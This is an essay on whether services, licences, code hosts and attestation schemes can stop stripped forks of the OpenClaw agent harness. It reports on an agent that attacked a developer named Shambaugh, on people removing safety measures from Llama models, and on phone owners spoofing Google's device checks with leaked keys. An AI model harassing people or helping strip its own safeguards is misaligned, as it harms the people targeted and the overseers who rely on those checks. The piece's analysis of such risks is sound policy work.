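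Credential issuers can also vet the software. Google requires developers of public apps that read people's Gmail to pass a review, and often an outside security assessment. However, apps registered for personal use don't need this review, so someone who hosts a stripped fork for themselves can avoid it.

Websites also often don't know whose agent is visiting. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way for agents to identify themselves. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on a website. The agent signs its requests with the private key and adds a header showing where to find the public one. The receiving server fetches the public key and checks the signature.

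According to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, OpenAI already signs its Operator agent's requests this way, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel can check signatures for the websites they serve. The working group had planned to finish its specifications by April 2026, but the document was still a draft in September.

A valid signature identifies whoever controls the key but gives no information about the harness. A stripped fork can sign its requests under a newly bought web address. Signing still makes operators easier to hold to account. Shambaugh would have had an address to complain about, and matplotlib's code host could have blocked it. A site could go further and accept only operators with an established reputation, but this would disadvantage newcomers. The working group aims not to create new choke points around the identity of non-browser clients.

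The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It launched a programme on agent standards in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed a project on how to identify agents and control what they may access. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), the project concerns agents inside companies and other large organisations and should lead to a practical guide. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the proposal. Such a guide would help IT departments that want to control their agents, but hostile operators wouldn't be obliged to follow it.

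A service that wants to know about the harness itself would have to ask for attestation. Jin argues in *ClawGuard* that services have a motive to do so, because users blame the service when a badly configured agent leaks data or loses money, and the service then has to handle the fraud investigation and recover the account. Jin works for Sahara AI, which develops ClawGuard and is working on an agent payment protocol that would grant access only to agents that meet cryptographic conditions. ClawGuard is a research prototype, and Jin names no service that requires it. The first service to require it would turn away almost every agent now in use, including many that have all their safeguards, and would probably lose them to competitors.

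### Approved clients on Android and the web

On Android phones, many services already require an approved client. An app can request an integrity verdict from Google's Play Integrity service (formerly SafetyNet). The app sends Google a value tied to the user's request, receives an encrypted verdict, and forwards it to the app's own server. The verdict shows whether the phone is Google-certified and whether the app is the version that Google Play distributed. A bank can then refuse to log in a customer with a modified phone or app. The app check is very close to what a service would need to detect a fork stripped of its safety layers.

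Owners of modified phones have tried for years to get past Google's device checks. They used tools that made a phone identify itself as an older certified model, or signed false statements with keys leaked from real devices. Google withdrew leaked keys when it found them, and in 2025 it began to rely much more on the phone's security hardware, which is harder to imitate. Many modified phones now fail the checks, though determined owners still get past them.

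The checks also exclude people who modify their phones to make them safer. GrapheneOS is a version of Android with stronger security, but Google hasn't certified it, so it doesn't pass the main device check. Some banking apps refuse to run on it but accept certified phones that have gone years without security updates. A bank could approve GrapheneOS through Android's underlying hardware attestation, which it supports, but each bank would have to add it to a list. Services using similar checks would also reject a hardened fork of OpenClaw, such as enclawed, unless they each chose to approve it.

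Four Google engineers proposed something similar for the web in 2023, called Web Environment Integrity. A website could request a token from a visitor's browser, issued by an attester such as the operating system's maker. The attester would sign the token to vouch for the browser and device, and the website would check the signature. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake accounts and cheating in games. They suggested that approved browsers withhold the token in a small share of cases, to stop sites from shutting out browsers that couldn't supply one.

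Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the plan, as did the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers. Critics feared that sites would refuse new browsers, unusual operating systems or people who blocked advertisements. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and kept only a narrower version for media players embedded in Android apps.

Android's checks probably survived because Google already certified the phones and ran the main app store, and because banks wanted the results. On the web, no company had a comparable position, and rival browser makers could object. Agents are closer to the web, because they run on many kinds of computer and no company issues a harness certification that websites in general would accept.

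### Plugin registries, code hosts and app stores

The owner of a plugin registry can block forks from using it. Microsoft publishes most of its code editor, VS Code, as open source, but the terms of its extension marketplace allow only Microsoft's own products to use it. In April 2025, Microsoft's C and C++ extension stopped working in Cursor and other forks. This inconvenienced users but didn't stop the forks, which could get extensions from Open VSX, an independent registry.

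ClawHub could likewise refuse forks of OpenClaw, but it would first have to recognise them, and their operators could copy skills from another installation. ClawHub can do more by vetting the skills it distributes. The Next Web reports that security researchers found 824 malicious entries among its 10,700 skills, 335 of them from one coordinated operation. Removing these protects everyone who installs skills from ClawHub, including people who use forks with the safety layers removed.

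Code hosts can delete a public fork and close its owner's account, but a fork that only lacks a safety check isn't malware and may not break the host's rules. Deletion also tends to be temporary. In October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the US recording industry. Copies soon appeared elsewhere, and GitHub restored the project the next month after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's lawyers disputed the complaint.

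App stores have more control on phones, especially where owners can't easily install software from elsewhere. They matter less for OpenClaw, which runs mainly on ordinary computers. A code host or store can make a fork without safety layers harder for casual users to find, but it has no control over copies on private machines.

### What a licence can forbid

Anyone may copy and change open-source code, and developers who want to keep the open-source label can do little about this. A licence that meets the Open Source Definition may require modified versions to carry a new name. It may also require people to publish their source changes as separate patches, as long as it lets them distribute programs built from the patched code. Neither requirement prevents anyone from removing a safety check.

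Responsible-use licences forbid harmful uses, so they do not qualify as open source. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under one, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which forbids exploiting or harming minors and requires people who pass on a modified version to include the same restrictions. People still used the model to make abuse images. The licence did little to deter them because they were already breaking criminal law. Meta's policy for its Llama 3.2 models also forbids users to intentionally remove safety measures. Versions of Llama modified to stop refusing requests are still easy to find on Hugging Face, and no court appears to have enforced such a clause.

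A court might well enforce a licence condition against removing safety layers if a company openly sold a fork without them. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 dispute over model-railway software, a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But the copyright holder would have to find the fork, identify who made it and pay for the lawsuit, which is rarely possible if the copy stays on a private machine.

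OpenClaw's maintainers could put future versions under a stricter licence, but existing versions would remain available under the MIT licence. HashiCorp adopted a stricter licence for Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers, in August 2023. Within weeks, other developers forked the last open version to create what is now called OpenTofu.

Some open-source licences protect the right to remove safeguards. The GNU General Public License, version 3 (GPLv3), was partly a response to TiVo, whose video recorders ran open-source code but rejected modified versions of it. A company that sells a consumer device containing GPLv3 software must normally give buyers the keys they need to install their own version. OpenClaw's MIT licence has no such requirement, so a company can sell a locked home assistant built on it. Under GPLv3, the company would normally have to let buyers install a version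 without the safety layers.

GPLv3 lets a manufacturer deny a modified program access to its network if the change seriously harms the network or breaks its communication rules. The manufacturer must still let buyers change their own devices, but it doesn't have to accept every altered device as a client. Courts in several countries have enforced the GPL's older duty to publish source code, but none seems to have forced a manufacturer to hand over keys under version 3.

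Developers can and do use trademark law to control the use of their names, but the software can continue under another name. In 2006, Mozilla told the makers of Debian, a version of Linux, that they couldn't call their modified browser Firefox without approval. Debian renamed it Iceweasel and distributed it under that name for about ten years. OpenClaw also changed its name after Anthropic sent a cease-and-desist letter over "Clawd", according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026).

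A trademark can help people who would otherwise mistake a stripped fork for the original. The OpenClaw Foundation could ask a code host or app store to remove a misleading copy on trademark grounds, even though the MIT licence allows the copying. It could also use a copyright takedown if the distributor had deleted the required licence notice. The distributor could resolve both complaints by restoring the notice and choosing a new name, without restoring any safeguard.

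### The dispute over approved clients

People who favour approved clients point out that an agent's safeguards often protect someone other than its operator. If code hosts accepted only agents with a known operator and an approved harness, the agent that attacked Shambaugh might never have gained access, or he would at least have known whom to hold responsible. Services would also have to investigate fewer faults that began on someone else's machine, which was part of Shihipar's case against unauthorised harnesses.

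The argument against these controls starts from the right to modify software. Requiring unmodified code blocks improvements as well as sabotage, as GrapheneOS users have found. Anthropic's terms for companies that include Claude Code in their products, for instance, forbid any change to the program, so a company couldn't ship a version with a stricter core. The company could still add checks through hooks. Anthropic is also preparing "mods", a new way to customise the harness, according to a post by Shihipar that Willison quotes. Supported extension points like these partly answer the objection, but the provider decides what they can change.

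Independent security research also depends on altered software. Rando and colleagues worked out what the hidden numbers in Stable Diffusion's filter represented and discovered that the filter ignored violence. Goldberg found that OpenClaw's documentation described hooks that the software never called. Under an approved-client rule, researchers could still take an agent apart on their own machines, but they would need an exemption to test an altered version against a live service, and somebody would have to decide who counted as a researcher.

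Attestation can also damage privacy, because a service may learn details of the user's machine and use them to recognise the same person later. Technical remedies exist, such as the Private Access Tokens that Apple introduced in 2022. These let a website confirm that Apple vouches for a device without learning which device it is, but the device still needs Apple's approval.

The power of gatekeepers is a harder problem, and events in 2026 gave critics good reason to worry about it. When Anthropic blocked programs posing as Claude Code, it also cut off staff at the rival company xAI, who had been using Claude through Cursor. VentureBeat reported the xAI cutoff as a separate decision, based on terms that forbid customers to build competing products. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open source. Cherny replied that the reasons were engineering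 constraints, and pointed to his own contributions to OpenClaw's efficiency. Even if he is right, a company could use the system that blocks unsafe clients to block competitors' clients too.

For many actions, a service can avoid the dispute by restricting the action itself, as a bank does with a payment limit. This works badly for conduct that is hard to define, such as harassment, where a service may need to know who the operator is. Requiring identification restricts operators less than requiring an approved client, because they can still modify their software, but it makes anonymous use harder.

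### How often people change the defaults

Defenders of built-in safety checks argue that good defaults still matter because most people never fork anything. Evidence from other software supports them, since few people turn on two-step verification when it is optional. In January 2018, a Google engineer disclosed that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, almost seven years after the company introduced it. Twitter's figure for the second half of 2020 was 2.3%. In 2021, Google switched it on automatically for more than 150 million people, and later reported that half as many of their accounts were being broken into.

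People who leave settings alone can also be exposed. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that many OpenClaw users were still running versions with known flaws, although fixes were available. A default can protect or expose the people who keep it, and Zhu and colleagues found that many harnesses have weak defaults.

People change a default that keeps interrupting them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. An approval prompt may appear dozens of times in an afternoon, whereas two-step verification interrupts people only when they log in. Willison noted that Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which a model reviews actions instead of the user, the default for most Claude Code subscribers.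 A default that interrupts people less often may protect more of them, if the reviewing model is good enough.

The argument from defaults is therefore sound for ordinary operators, provided the safeguard doesn't get in their way too often. The argument doesn't apply to the few who set out to remove the safeguard, and even a few people can do a lot of harm. It also holds only if people start from the original project. Someone who installs QClaw or KimiClaw gets whatever defaults Tencent or Moonshot chose, without having forked anything.
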